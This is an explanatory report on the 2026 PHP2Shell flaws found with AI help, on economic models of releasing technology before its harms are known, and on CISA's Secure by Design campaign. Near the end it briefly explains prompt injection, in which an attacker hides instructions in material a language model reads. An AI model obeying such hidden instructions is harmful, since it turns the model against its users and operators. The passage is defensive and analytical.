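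On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP. Calif says it found the flaws on 1 August with the help of a large language model. On 11 August it showed PHP's developers that the problem from 2024 could let an attacker without a password run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August after its own AI-assisted search. The foundation then made the repair its top priority. The developers changed nearly 200 source files and added more than 10,000 lines, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by VietNamNet's *Công ty của kỹ sư người Việt phát hiện lỗ hổng* (roughly, "Vietnamese engineer's company discovers vulnerability").

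PHP's developers planned to release the patch on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologized and said that a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The developers moved the release forward to 21 October.

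Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of the mistakes that followed. On the evening of 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after Calif deleted it. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch under embargo, published a repaired version more than six hours early. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the repair before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up.

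The patches came out on 21 October. The NSA told organizations to install them immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, and many chose to go offline. French authorities closed local government sites, including one for the Paris police. The Dutch took down their national digital identity service, and Australia's cybersecurity site, which carried the official advice on the flaws, also went offline. Wikipedia's operator shut down many supporting services. These shutdowns were precautions, so people lost access whether or not an attacker had reached the systems.

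### Whether attackers were already using the flaws

Reports that week conflicted. Amazon's security chief wrote that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, against one of the company's honeypots, which are decoy systems used to observe attackers. Other attempts followed before the embargo ended. But Amazon did not know whether any attempt would have worked against a real website, or how the first attacker had learned about the flaws. Information Age (2026) quoted Australia's cyber agency as "not aware of active exploitation", and OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Scribner, 2026, in *Black October*).

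These statements are compatible if "exploitation" means a successful attack in some of them and an attempt in others. The first success that outside specialists accepted came later. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that an attacker had run code on a honeypot belonging to Perplexity, an AI company. A well-known researcher who had followed the case called it the best confirmation he had seen. Because the honeypot was a decoy, no real organization lost anything. Attacks on working systems soon followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Check Point, which makes security gateways for company networks, traced campaigns against its products back to 30 October, and that some of the attackers left backdoors and destructive tools.

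The time to exploit for PHP2Shell therefore depends on which event counts.

| Event | Date in October 2026 | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on an Amazon decoy, not known to have worked | 17 | −4 |
| Confirmed success on a Perplexity decoy | By 27 | 6 or fewer |
| Campaigns against Check Point gateways | 30 | 9 |

This case would count as an attack before the patch in a dataset of attempts, but as more than a week of warning in a dataset of confirmed break-ins. Such differences may explain part of the gap between Healey's figures and Mandiant's.

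About three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts with only a handful of confirmed successes, the security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). He adds that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins may still come to light. Because servers differ, a reliable attack is much harder to build than a demonstration. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says many of the exploits in circulation were clearly AI-generated by people who could not make them work. But Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that by 19 November a security firm had found dozens of compromised firewalls, and that suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government.

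### What followed in November

Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations. By early November the number had fallen to around 29 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). So about 63 percent were still unpatched roughly two weeks after the release. Rescorla had found more than two-thirds unpatched after the same interval in 2002. On 19 November Cybernews reported that more than half of the PHP installations were still unpatched.

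These counts are rough. Scanners usually check the version number a server reports, but 62 percent of PHP servers do not report one, and some vendors patch an old version without changing its number. Other estimates of exposed hosts ranged from two million to over five million, perhaps because they counted machines rather than installations.

Many owners also had no simple update to install. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, often because upgrading meant revising the website's own code. Volunteers and commercial suppliers adapted the fix for many old versions, but website owners had to know where to find it.

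On 19 November PHP's developers released patches for 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the critical ones with AI models. All of them needed unusual settings, so they were less dangerous than the October pair. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the release also completed one of the October fixes, which had left part of the problem in place. PHP's developers and several outside firms had worked for ten weeks on that first repair.

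### Debt come due, or debt repaid

Many commentators on the PHP emergency described it as technical debt, meaning the future work of repairing software that someone built quickly or stopped maintaining. In this reading, people deployed first for thirty years and now have to make the repairs. Healey quotes Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, who expects "our legacy technical debt" to come due as AI finds old flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

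PHP fits this description well, with a small team maintaining software that most of the web relied on. According to Tom's Hardware, the foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. AI helped them but also added to their workload. Since 1 July, the security team had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

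The economist Paul Krugman takes the argument furthest, expecting AI-powered hacking to push the web toward something like gated communities, where outsiders need permission to enter. He estimates, from a rough calculation he does not publish, that the open internet raised GDP by around 10 percent and that a more closed one would lose part of that gain. Even on this pessimistic view, deploying first left the economy better off in the long run. He worries more about the next few years, because businesses have already dismantled the travel agencies and other arrangements that the open web replaced.

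The more hopeful reading is that AI is now clearing the backlog of flaws. Rob Joyce, another former White House cyber coordinator, compares the coming years to a cleansing forest fire that clears out old software. Healey adds that the software that replaces it could have far fewer flaws. The PHP case gives this some support. In 2024 the developers suspected a flaw but couldn't show that it was dangerous, and the repair stalled. In 2026 Calif proved the danger within two weeks of starting its audit, and work on the repair began in earnest without anyone having to suffer an attack first. That is a better way to learn than Rescorla's administrators had, and it weakens the assumption that defenders learn mainly from attacks.

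But the head start may not last long. Wiz found the same flaws within about two weeks of Calif's report, so a determined attacker with similar models, possibly including open-weight ones, might have found them too. Amazon's honeypot record from 17 October may be a sign of this, or the attacker may have got the information from someone inside the embargo.

The two readings mostly describe different steps of the cycle. AI clearly sped up discovery, and probably the writing of exploits. The PHP figures show no sign that it sped up patch installation, which was about as slow as in 2002. Few break-ins were confirmed, in good part because these flaws were hard to exploit. An equally widespread flaw that was easy to exploit would have left the same tens of millions of unpatched installations open to attack.

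As with HTTPS, installation was easiest where one company could do it for many customers. The company behind WordPress.com said that users of its hosted service were safe, while Card notes that people on shared hosting had to wait for their providers. Healey expects AI's defensive benefits to go mainly to organizations with large security budgets and to those protected by the big AI companies and platforms. Medical devices, home routers and industrial equipment would mostly lack that protection, and many of them run old software that nobody is scheduled to update.

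## Economic models of releasing first and fixing later

A month after PHP's developers released their emergency patch, more than half of PHP installations were still open to attack. Such delays can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. A website owner who puts off an update saves time at once, while much of the damage from a break-in may fall on the site's visitors, and companies that depend on PHP can use it without paying for its upkeep. Economists study who gains from such choices and who is harmed by them. Some have also built models of when it is best for society to release a technology before anyone knows that it is safe. These models lead to opposite conclusions, depending mainly on whether people can undo a release and whether they can discover harm without one.

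### Why vendors release insecure products

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson argued that computers are insecure at least as much because of bad incentives as bad engineering. He had studied fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

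An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. The economist Hal Varian saw one in the attacks of early 2000, when attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian thought a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software for their own protection, but would hardly spend $1 to keep the machine from being used to attack Amazon.

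Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. Anderson explained how this affects the market with the economist George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer facing even odds would offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars stay on the market, and once buyers notice this the price falls to $1,000. Likewise, a software vendor who spends more on security can't get a higher price for it.

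Independent grading could solve this problem, but it matters who pays the grader. The government evaluated Orange Book products itself and relied on the results. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid their evaluators, so they had a reason to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the scheme had worked properly in none of them.

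Selling the insecure version first may make buyers even less willing to pay for security. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people get used to the price of an insecure product and may then refuse to pay extra for protection they would have bought if there had been no cheaper version.

Vendors also gain a lot by releasing early. Software is more useful when more people use it, costs little to copy, and is expensive for customers to replace, so a few companies tend to win each market. Anderson therefore thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was "perfectly rational" for a company. Strict security can hurt a new operating system because it makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract customers.

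This explains why vendors release early, but it doesn't show that society is worse off, since customers also gain from having a useful product sooner.

### Patching as a business decision

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang model a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. An early release has more bugs, but customers can start using it sooner.

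The main assumption is that once a company has written a patch, it can copy it to another customer for almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $100 per customer for 10,000 customers, but ten cents per customer for 10 million. A carmaker that recalls cars for a $100 repair pays $1 million for 10,000 cars, but $1 billion for 10 million. So a software company with a larger market has more reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later. In the corresponding model of physical goods, market size does not affect quality.

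When costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterwards. The software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it bears the whole cost of patching but can't charge customers the full value of having the product sooner. The 2003 working paper by Arora, Caulkins and Telang adds a second company to the model, and the company with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but earlier use and better patching compensate customers for them.

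Competition seems to matter in practice too. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected how long vendors took to patch them.

*Sell First, Fix Later* is the best economic argument for deploying first. It applies well to bugs that annoy paying customers until a patch removes them, but much less well to the worms of 2003, because customers had to install each patch themselves and much of the harm fell on other people.

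Patches also cost more to write than the model's emphasis on copying might suggest. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 NIST report which found that fixing an error after release costs 30 times as much as fixing it during design. A vendor may still prefer to fix the error after release if looking for it earlier would have delayed sales to millions of customers.

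Early customers also do some of the testing. August and Niculescu (2013) quote a 2002 Microsoft statement that error reports had helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update. But those reports mostly reveal accidental failures, since attackers don't report the flaws they find.

Anderson showed why such flaws are hard for defenders to find before attackers do. If a large program has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10 percent, ten times what his assumptions imply, so the correct figures strengthen his point.) He suggested that a better compiler, the tool that turns a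 programmer's text into a running program, might remove a whole class of flaws at once, and that designers can try to keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to test thoroughly.

Incentives also depend on who runs the software. According to *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that runs its software for customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. Developers of hosted AI models therefore have somewhat more reason to care about flaws than developers who publish open weights.

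### Adopting a technology whose harms are unknown

A software company knows that its product has bugs and roughly what bugs do, but people adopting AI may not know whether it will cause serious harm at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models an economy of many sectors that all start with an old, safe technology. A new technology improves faster but may cause a "disaster", meaning serious harm in every sector using it. If a disaster happens, some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The harm is proportional to the new technology's quality, because a more capable AI can do more damage when misused.

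Acemoglu and Lensman ask what a planner, an imaginary decision maker who acts for society as a whole, should do. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the planner would put the chance at about 8 percent, and after 40 at about 3 percent. The planner should move a sector to the new technology when, roughly:

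**yearly gain from switching > chance that the disaster strikes that year × chance that the sector is then stuck × total loss from being stuck**

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 1 percent chance of a disaster in the first year. They also assume that half of the sectors would then be stuck with the new technology, and that the harm in a sector would be one to five times what it produces with that technology. The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the risk falls. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent.

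So, surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly, because the harm grows along with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year. At that rate, harm that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a total value today of about $71, which is $1 divided by the 1.4 percent difference between the two rates. If the harm grows by 3.8 percent a year, the total is $500. The benefits also stretch so far into the future that losing a few early years matters less.

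The 60-year figure is fragile because it depends on a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero. The surprising result also reverses if the harm would be smaller than the technology's benefits, in which case faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster, though still gradually.

Private companies would adopt faster than the planner, because they count only the part of the harm that falls on them, as in Anderson's examples. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the regulator would have to know a great deal about each sector's harms. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing its order. Acemoglu and Lensman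 therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

### When only use reveals harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. They call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans changed this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, harm can become apparent only when people use the technology, and wider use makes this more likely. He calls this "learning by doing" and the alternative "lab learning".

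Gans's planner decides how widely to release AI in one period, sees whether harm appears, and decides again for a second period. Suppose the benefit is 10 per period, the harm is 100, and both periods count equally. A planner who could learn nothing would release only if the chance of harm was below 10 percent. A planner who learns from use and can withdraw the technology should release it everywhere at once if the chance of harm is below about 18 percent. The first period is then a gamble, but if it goes badly the planner avoids a second bad one. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 22 percent, because a plus sign became a minus in the last step.)

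If the planner can't withdraw the technology, learning by release does more harm, because a harmful technology stays in use. The table shows Gans's results relative to those for a planner who can't learn. An optimistic planner expects the benefits to outweigh the harm on average.

| How people discover harm | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Release faster | Optimist: release more slowly. Pessimist: release faster, in some cases |
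| Through testing, without use | No change | Optimist: release more slowly. Pessimist: no change |

A pessimist who would otherwise not release the technology might try it on a limited scale in case it turns out to be safe. Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, also published a summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which goes further than his results. It concludes there is "no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal harm, but in the model, an optimist who cannot undo a release still has a reason to hold back.

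Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people find out about harm, a factual question, rather than about how much harm matters. In the internet's history, people have discovered problems both through study and through use. Bellovin found weaknesses in TCP/IP by studying the protocols, and Calif found the PHP flaws in an audit. But it took years of use to reveal the market power of a few large companies, which David Clark did not foresee.

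Gans makes a similar distinction. Testing before release works fairly well for drugs and building materials, because tests are a good guide to how they behave in use. It works less well when people change what they do in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but affect behavior much more broadly once everyone uses it. The models don't provide evidence on how well tests find the harms of AI.

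Learning from use can also be slow. In a guest article for Business & Finance, Gans recalls Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded gasoline and Freon, a chemical used in refrigerators. The lead poisoned people, chlorofluorocarbons such as Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both. Scientists noticed the damage to the ozone layer only after decades of use.

### A worked example

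An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. A technology yields benefits of 10 a year for ten years. There is a 5 percent chance that it also does harm of 100 a year, for a net loss of 90 a year. Future years count as much as the present one.

- Release now, and withdraw after one year if the technology is harmful. A harmless technology is worth 100 over the ten years, and a harmful one costs 90 before people withdraw it. The expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 90 = **90.5**.
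- Release now, with no way to withdraw. A harmful technology now costs 90 in each of ten years, so the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = **50**.
- Wait a year for a test that reveals the truth. A harmless technology is worth 90 over the remaining nine years, and nobody releases a harmful one. The expected value is 0.95 × 90 = **85.5**.

Releasing now is the better choice if people can withdraw the technology, and waiting is much better if they can't, even though the benefit, the harm and the probability are the same in both cases. The table also includes some other choices.

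| Choice | Can withdraw after a year | Cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 90.5 | 50.0 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 81.0 | 45.0 |
| Release to a tenth of users, if this is sure to reveal any harm | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Release to a tenth of users, if this has a one-in-ten chance of revealing harm | 82.0 | 49.1 |

If harm shows up only through use, waiting a year gains nothing and loses that year's benefits. If a trial with a tenth of users is enough to reveal the harm, it is worth 82, compared with 50 for full release. But in Gans's model, a trial of that size has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. When people can't withdraw the technology, that trial is slightly worse than releasing to everyone.

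An imperfect test can be good enough. If nobody can undo a release, waiting is worth 45 with a useless test and 85.5 with a perfect one. Its value passes 50 once the test catches more than about 12 percent of harmful cases. A test that sometimes rejects harmless technologies would have to catch a larger share of harmful ones.

Withdrawal, however, has to be both reliable and quick. Releasing now beats waiting for a perfect test only if the chance that withdrawal fails is below about 12 percent, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume 50 percent in their illustration. If people need three years to notice the harm and withdraw the technology, releasing now is worth 81.5, less than waiting. If the harm were more than 200 a year instead of 100, waiting would be better even if the harm lasted only one year. An AI developer can shut down a hosted model much more easily than it can recall published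 weights, so the same probabilities of harm can justify releasing a hosted model but not publishing its weights.

The internet falls between the two columns because nobody could withdraw it, but engineers could repair it. Suppose people can't withdraw the technology in the example but can reduce its harm after the first year. Releasing now is then better than waiting for the perfect test if repairs remove at least four-fifths of the harm from the second year onward. Repairs to the internet's shared protocols were much slower than that.

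### What the models leave out

The comparison with the internet is also limited because Gans assumes that a harmful technology does more damage than good, as do Acemoglu and Lensman in their main case. Few people think this of the internet. Clark and Krugman both judge that it has done more good than harm, so withdrawing it would have been a mistake even with full knowledge of the damage. For a technology like that, it is more useful to ask which protections to add before release and how long each would take than to ask only whether to release or wait.

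Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is also risk-neutral, treating a 5 percent chance of losing 900 the same as a certain loss of 45. Many people would accept a certain loss of more than 45 to avoid the gamble, especially if it risked deaths or a disaster nobody could recover from. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that the best policy depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. They also warn that nobody has good estimates of most of the numbers in their model. Adding up gains and losses across society also ignores who gains and who loses, which is much of what Thierer and Easterly disagree about.

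In the models, harm is unknown at first because it is hard to know, but people in real companies sometimes don't look for it. Bliss and colleagues call many harms "willfully unforeseen", because companies reward employees for writing code and rarely for asking what could go wrong. A developer who expects testing to bring only bad news has little reason to test well. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a related problem with taxing harm: a developer who sincerely believes that its system is safe expects to pay little tax and so releases it, and the regulator cannot see what developers believe. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of the trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

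For AI, the most important omission from these models is competitors who release anyway. In Gans's model, one planner decides for everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman also model private companies, but with only one in each sector, so no company faces a rival in its own market. Suppose instead that two developers have the technology from the example and nobody can withdraw it after release. The expected value to society is 85.5 if both wait for the perfect test, but about 50 if either releases to everyone now. A developer who waits while the other releases prevents no harm and loses a year of customers, and perhaps the whole market, because of the advantages of being early that Anderson described. Each developer who expects the other to release will therefore probably release too, although everyone would be better off if both waited.

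Making vendors liable for the harm they cause would weaken this temptation, but only for vendors that courts can reach. A government can act as the planner for the companies it regulates, but it has much less influence over a developer in another country. This is one reason Amodei's proposal for pacing AI development includes international coordination. A company can let in outside evaluators on its own, but waiting protects the public only if other developers of the same technology also wait.

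## Secure by Design: the campaign to make vendors build security in, and its extension to AI

In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began a campaign called Secure by Design to persuade software vendors to build security into their products, against the incentives that Anderson had described. CISA could not fine companies for selling insecure software or subsidize those that did better. The campaign gives a rough idea of what persuasion alone can achieve, though it was not set up to make its results easy to measure.

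### The argument and the pledge

In February 2023 Easterly, CISA's director, argued in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University and in *Foreign Affairs* that vendors should be responsible for security, because they can fix a weakness once for everyone, while each customer has to cope with it separately. On 13 April CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several foreign agencies turned this into guidance with three principles. As THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors* (2023) summarizes them, vendors should take ownership of their customers' security, be transparent and accountable, and make security a priority for company leadership.

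In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly compares today's software with cars before seat belts. Drivers were blamed for deaths that better design would have prevented, until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the public demand that followed changed the industry. The comparison is good, but it fits a voluntary campaign rather badly, because Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966 and federal rules soon required seat belts in new cars.

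CISA opened the Secure by Design pledge to software companies in May 2024. The table lists the pledge's seven goals, each with the closest duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union law from the same year.

| Goal in the pledge | Example of a step | Nearest duty in the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password | Switch it on by default | Prevent unauthorized access (the law names no method) |
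| Fewer default passwords | Give each installation its own random password | Sell products with secure default settings |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of one or more whole classes | Use database commands that users' text cannot alter | Limit the openings for attack (the law names no class) |
| More customers installing patches | Install updates automatically | Automatic security updates by default, where applicable |
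| A policy for people who report flaws | Promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith | A disclosure policy |
| Complete and timely CVE records | State the type of weakness in each record | Publish details of flaws once fixed |
| Evidence of intrusions | Include activity logs at no extra charge | Record relevant activity inside the product |

The third goal is the most ambitious. SQL injection, for example, is an attack on programs that look things up in a database. A carelessly written program builds its database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so an attacker can type part of a command into the box for a name, and the database will run it. If the program instead sends the command and the user's text separately, the database never treats the text as a command. A vendor that does this everywhere removes every SQL injection flaw in its product, including those nobody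 has found, which is much better than patching them one at a time.

Signing commits a company to very little, however. In CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a company promises a good-faith effort over one year. It chooses which products to start with and which class of vulnerability to work on. If it makes no measurable progress, CISA encourages it to explain why. The pledge covers business software and cloud services, but not consumer products or connected devices. It isn't legally binding, and CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

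### What the signers did

Published counts of signers differ widely, mainly because they come from different dates. CISA announced 68 companies at the launch, and its *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 183 at one point and 267 later. Easterly wrote of more than 250 shortly before she left office in January 2025, and Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 that April. Bright Defense, a security company, counted 367 on CISA's list in July 2026 (*CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, 2026). If the last two figures are right, about 21 companies a month signed in the first eleven months and fewer than five a month after that.

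Only ten of the 267 signers are listed in CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, though others reported results on their own websites. Some of the changes were substantial. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, said it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Microsoft reported assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work over 11 months. Sophos, a security company, admitted in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal.

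These changes are hard to credit to the pledge. Microsoft started its security program in November 2023, six months before the pledge. Snowflake acted after attackers used stolen passwords to get into many of its customers' accounts in 2024. The pledge may have made such companies move faster or say more in public, but they had other strong reasons to act.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the pledge reduced vulnerabilities. A reasonable test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024, and count only flaws of the classes each signer had promised to reduce. A simple count of CVE records wouldn't be a reliable test because, as CISA warns, a company working hard to reduce a class of flaws may report more of them at first, since it is looking for them.

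The closest evidence is a review of 2024 and 2025 that CISA published in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Most break-ins came from criminals scanning the internet for known flaws. Three of the ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a 2007 standard because they were well documented and easy to exploit. The reporter concludes that voluntary pledges have "underdelivered".

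That is probably fair, but the figures don't prove it. The review does not separate signers from other companies, and much of the exploited software was on sale long before the pledge. Easterly had earlier found ten of the 13 unforgivable defects on the 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous types. Her count and the review's use lists of different lengths, so comparing them doesn't show whether things got better or worse.

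The PHP emergency showed another limit of Secure by Design, which assumes that somebody sells the software and can afford to redesign it. Check Point, whose gateways attackers hit through PHP, is on CISA's longer list of signers. But PHP itself is free, and much of the web runs on software that has no such seller.

### What became of it after 2025

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the campaign's main architects, resigned from CISA in April 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the agency. Bridget Bean, then CISA's executive director, said the agency remained committed to the principles even as its "approaches to Secure by Design evolve", according to TechRadar's *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations*.

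The government then dropped the one part of its policy that had some means of enforcement. After Russian hackers allegedly got into federal agencies through the software company SolarWinds, a 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office barred agencies from buying software from vendors that couldn't sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to add this requirement to the general federal purchasing rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes, and on 23 January 2026 the budget office rescinded the requirement itself.

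According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the office said the process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and did not address insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for. It may still use the old form and may write contracts that let it demand a list of a product's software components.

CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* quotes Nick Leiserson, a cyber official under President Biden, who disputes that the form was a burden. The government had estimated that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. Leiserson expects more paperwork now, because each agency can design its own form. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, did not find the form especially burdensome either, and says that a company with a mature security program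 would almost certainly meet the standard behind it. He worried that the form asked for too little. Lipner's view gives some support to both sides. A form that good vendors pass easily adds little work, but it improves security only if weaker vendors change what they do, and no one has shown that they did. The government's C2 rule for operating systems raised the same doubt in the 1990s.

CISA still endorses Secure by Design. It named the campaign in a bulletin in December 2025 and again in July 2026, when it published advice with four partner agencies on handling reports from security researchers. The July advice drew on CISA's own failure to handle such a report. In May a reporter had asked CISA about some of its internal access keys that were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance*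 (2026), the researcher who found the keys had sent nine emails without an answer. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". In late October CISA released a strategy for the years to 2030. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the agency plans more guidance on software security and will concentrate its resources on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage. Vendors still have CISA's advice, but fewer people work on it and there is no common purchasing rule.

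### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union made similar duties compulsory through the Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

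The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including the consumer devices that CISA left out. It mostly doesn't cover standalone online services, which the pledge included. Manufacturers have to supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. That would help with unsupported versions like those that slowed the PHP repair, although the Act has lighter requirements for free open-source projects than for commercial vendors.

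The Act puts safeguards first in that a product must meet its requirements before it goes on sale. But manufacturers can assess most products themselves, and products must be free only of *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, so a company that doesn't look for vulnerabilities won't know of any. The Act tries to close this gap by requiring regular security tests. How well that works depends on how strictly national authorities check, and there will be no evidence on the Act's main requirements until 2028 at the earliest.

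### "AI is a type of software system"

In August 2023 CISA applied the campaign to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argue that people surround AI with "mysticism" when it is a kind of software, and they call it the "high interest credit card" of technical debt. They conclude that AI developers, like other developers, should give flaws CVE numbers, list the components and data that a model depends on, and make sure that opening a model file can't run hidden code on the user's machine.

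They accept that some problems are unique to AI. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a self-driving car misreads the road, or so that a security camera's software misses an object. But they would deal with ordinary weaknesses first, because someone who wants to change a model's output may not need an altered image if the server running the model has a known, unpatched flaw.

This is sensible advice about priorities, but the claim that AI is just software is weaker when it comes to removing whole classes of flaws, which is where the campaign is strongest. A database can keep a command separate from a user's text, but a language model receives its developer's instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of text, and developers have no reliable way to make it obey only their instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in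 material the model reads. Developers can make these attacks less likely to succeed, but they do not yet have an equivalent of the database's separation between commands and text.

In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA developed. Under these nonbinding guidelines, providers of AI systems should take responsibility for their users' security and release a system only after suitable security tests, such as having specialists attack it.

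In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and partners in other countries published guidance for organizations that run AI systems developed by others. Its recommendations include controlling access to the model's weights and checking a model before using it. Much of that work falls on the customer, which Secure by Design was meant to avoid, but it is hard to see who else could do it when an organization runs a downloaded model on its own machines. In July 2026 CIS and SAFECode (2026), two nonprofit security organizations, updated their own Secure by Design guide to say that developers should test and review AI-written code as thoroughly as code written by people.

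### Protecting the model and protecting people from it

All of this guidance is about security, which means protecting an AI system from attackers. Safety, in the sense that matters most in the debate over releasing AI, means preventing harm that the model does or helps someone do. Lai and Spring mention the discussions about "safe and fair" AI and guardrails for the most powerful systems, and say that AI must be Secure by Design however those discussions turn out. The 18-country guidelines also do not cover safety and fairness tests.

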